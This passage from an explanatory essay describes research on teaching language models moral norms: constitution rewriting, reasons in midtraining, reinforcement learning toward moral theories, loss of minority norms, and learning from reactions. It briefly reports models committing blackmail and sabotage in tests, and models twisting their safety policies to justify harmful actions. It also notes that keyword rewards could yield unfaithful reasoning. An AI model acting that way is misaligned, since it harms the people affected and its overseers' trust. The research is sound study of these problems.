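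A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, even though it looked quite different from the tests. In these examples, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and Claude replied. Claude then rewrote each reply to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

These are large improvements, but they came from little new moral information. People wrote the constitution, and Claude wrote the examples. The tests concerned blackmail and sabotage, which people have condemned in writing for centuries. The experiments therefore show that reasons can help a model apply what it knows, but not that a model can acquire knowledge nobody has stated.

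Reasons may also affect what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Like the verdicts on Denise and Frank, the examples fitted more than one explanation, and the stated reason apparently determined which value the model learned.

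The same researchers compared three sets of instructions built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations, and one added more detailed rules of about the same length as the explanations. With the rules alone, one model twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations to 2%.

However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as the available data and code allowed, and found less support for that explanation. If reasons change what a model learns from examples, then documents and examples together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The evidence for this was weak and varied a lot between models. The paper found strong evidence for a simpler explanation, that training on pro-American documents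 makes a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese.

### Rewarding a way of reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to follow a particular moral theory. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) used dilemmas on which people disagree, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each one as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who puts duties first) and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time. An and Du then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each theory. It gained 3 points for choosing that theory's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also gained 0.3 points for each of the theory's key words in its reasoning, up to 2 points.

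The model was trained on 119 dilemmas and tested on 50 others. The alignment score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The score for virtue ethics started at 0.586 and did not improve, perhaps because the model already favoured it.

These scores are not percentages of correct answers. If sᶠ is the share of theory f's preferred actions that the model chooses, its score is

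exp(sᶠ/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(s/τ) over all three theories

where τ is a setting that controls how much the formula exaggerates differences. With τ at 0.1, for example, a model that chose 90% of the utilitarian actions and 50% of the actions favoured by each of the other theories would score 0.96 for utilitarianism. An and Du also reported the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which favours lucky moments. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse.

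The training changed how the model decided new cases, which is useful if a developer knows which theory to teach. But the training content came from another language model's version of three well-documented theories, so it contained no unwritten knowledge. The reward for key words could also teach a model to sound utilitarian without making its explanations faithful.

### What training can take away

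Training on one group's norms can make a model worse at representing another's. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*) trained models towards one side of each of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had left out of the training.

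The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they were less able to recognise which answer a collectivist, say, would give, rather than because they refused. Further training on recognising the two sides restored much of this ability while mostly leaving the model's own preference in place.

The mathematics of reward training explains why a small majority can have a large effect. In the standard version, if two answers start out equally likely, the trained model prefers the first by odds of

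exp(β × the difference in reward)

where β measures how far training may move the model from its starting point. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the first answer. A standard reward model would then learn a difference of log(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 10, the trained model prefers the majority's answer by about 7 to 1, and with β at 20, by about 55 to 1. A developer who collected the norms of a minority could therefore lose most of them again by pooling everyone's ratings.

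### Learning from sight and social feedback

Children also learn by watching what people do and noticing how others react. A model could do something similar by training on images or video, or by receiving rewards that depend on people's reactions. It would then get the information from the situation itself, without anyone having to describe it. Photographs contain moral information that short captions leave out.

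Reactions are hard to interpret, though. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of a child who visits a restaurant for the first time and sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, which suggests that throwing shells is allowed but doesn't show whether everyone is expected to do it.

Their own system was hand-built, used no deep learning, and learned from sentences such as "You should share with others". It is still relevant because it separated how common an act is from whether people permit it. Cheating, for example, is common but forbidden. A model that learned from video without this distinction might classify anything people often do as acceptable.

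Olson and Forbus used Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose the silence in the restaurant gives a weight of 0.4 to "allowed", meaning either optional or required, and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. Then a waiter frowns, which gives 0.7 to "forbidden" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The theory multiplies the weights, discards the contradictory combination of "allowed" and "forbidden", and rescales the rest. The weight on "forbidden" becomes

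(0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.58

By the same method, "allowed" gets about 0.17, and 0.25 remains uncommitted. The child now leans towards thinking the shells belong in the bowl but could still change its mind.

Chatbots already learn from one kind of social feedback, the rankings that human raters give in post-training. But the raters are not the people affected by the advice, and the model never sees anyone look disappointed. The invented-norm experiments did not test learning from such reactions either, because nobody trained the newcomer on the silences it met.

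A useful experiment would be to train two copies of the same model on the same social encounters, one from video that included people's reactions and the other from a detailed written account. If the first did better on encounters involving norms neither had read about, sight and feedback would have added something the text lacked. But reactions would still show only what people dislike, and people sometimes dislike things that are right, such as an honest answer.

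### One norm through all five methods

The norm against reading another passenger's phone on a train is a good example for comparing the methods. None of these studies tested it, so the following outcomes are predictions. Most people could state the basic rule if asked, but few could say how long a glance may last before it becomes reading, or list the cases where reading on is justified, as it might be if a message threatens someone.

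One method is to have workers write norms down. For example, a worker sees the situation "Reading a stranger's messages on the train" and writes "It's rude to read over someone's shoulder". Other workers label this as bad but legal, with wide agreement. A model trained on the rule learns that the norm exists and roughly how strong it is. It does not learn how long a glance may last, because no worker would think to include that in a rule written for a five-year-old.

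**Drawing out latent knowledge.** To judge whether a phone is private, the model labels related cases without help, including a diary left open, a flatmate's letters and a stranger's newspaper. The diary and the letters support calling the phone private, while the newspaper supports calling it acceptable for others to read. A model that has read many stories about diaries would probably reach the usual verdict. If passengers in some region happily share their screens and nobody has written about it, the model would misjudge cases there.

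**Extracting experts' knowledge.** The obvious experts are experienced commuters, but their skill is in where they look, which conversations would not record. Transcripts of train staff handling complaints would contain related knowledge, such as how to offer someone another seat without accusing anybody. That could improve the model's advice about what to do after an offence, but it would not teach it when behaviour becomes offensive.

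**Training on reasons.** Developers explain that the norm against reading a stranger's phone exists because people want some privacy even in public and a screen is hard to hide in a crowded carriage. The model can then extend the norm to cash machines and laptops, and work out that looking is fine when the owner holds up the phone to share a photograph. A bare rule about phones would cover none of these cases. The choice of moral theory also matters, since a model rewarded for simple utilitarian reasoning might decide that reading is harmless if the owner never notices.

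**Learning from video and reactions.** Cameras could record how long people's eyes rest on a neighbour's screen and when the neighbour tilts it away. This is the only one of the five methods that could supply the length of an acceptable glance without anyone having to describe it. It would take a great deal of data, because most glances go unnoticed. Suppose neighbours notice one unwelcome glance in ten and visibly react to 40% of those. Then 96% of unwelcome glances produce no reaction, and neither do any of the welcome ones. After 20 glances without a reaction, the evidence that looking is acceptable is only

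(1 ÷ 0.96)²⁰ ≈ 2.3

or 2.3 to 1. A model that treated every silence as approval would be far too confident. It could also learn more from the reactions than anyone intended. If passengers hide their phones more quickly from a young man in a hood than from a woman in a suit, the model may conclude that the same glance is worse when he does it.
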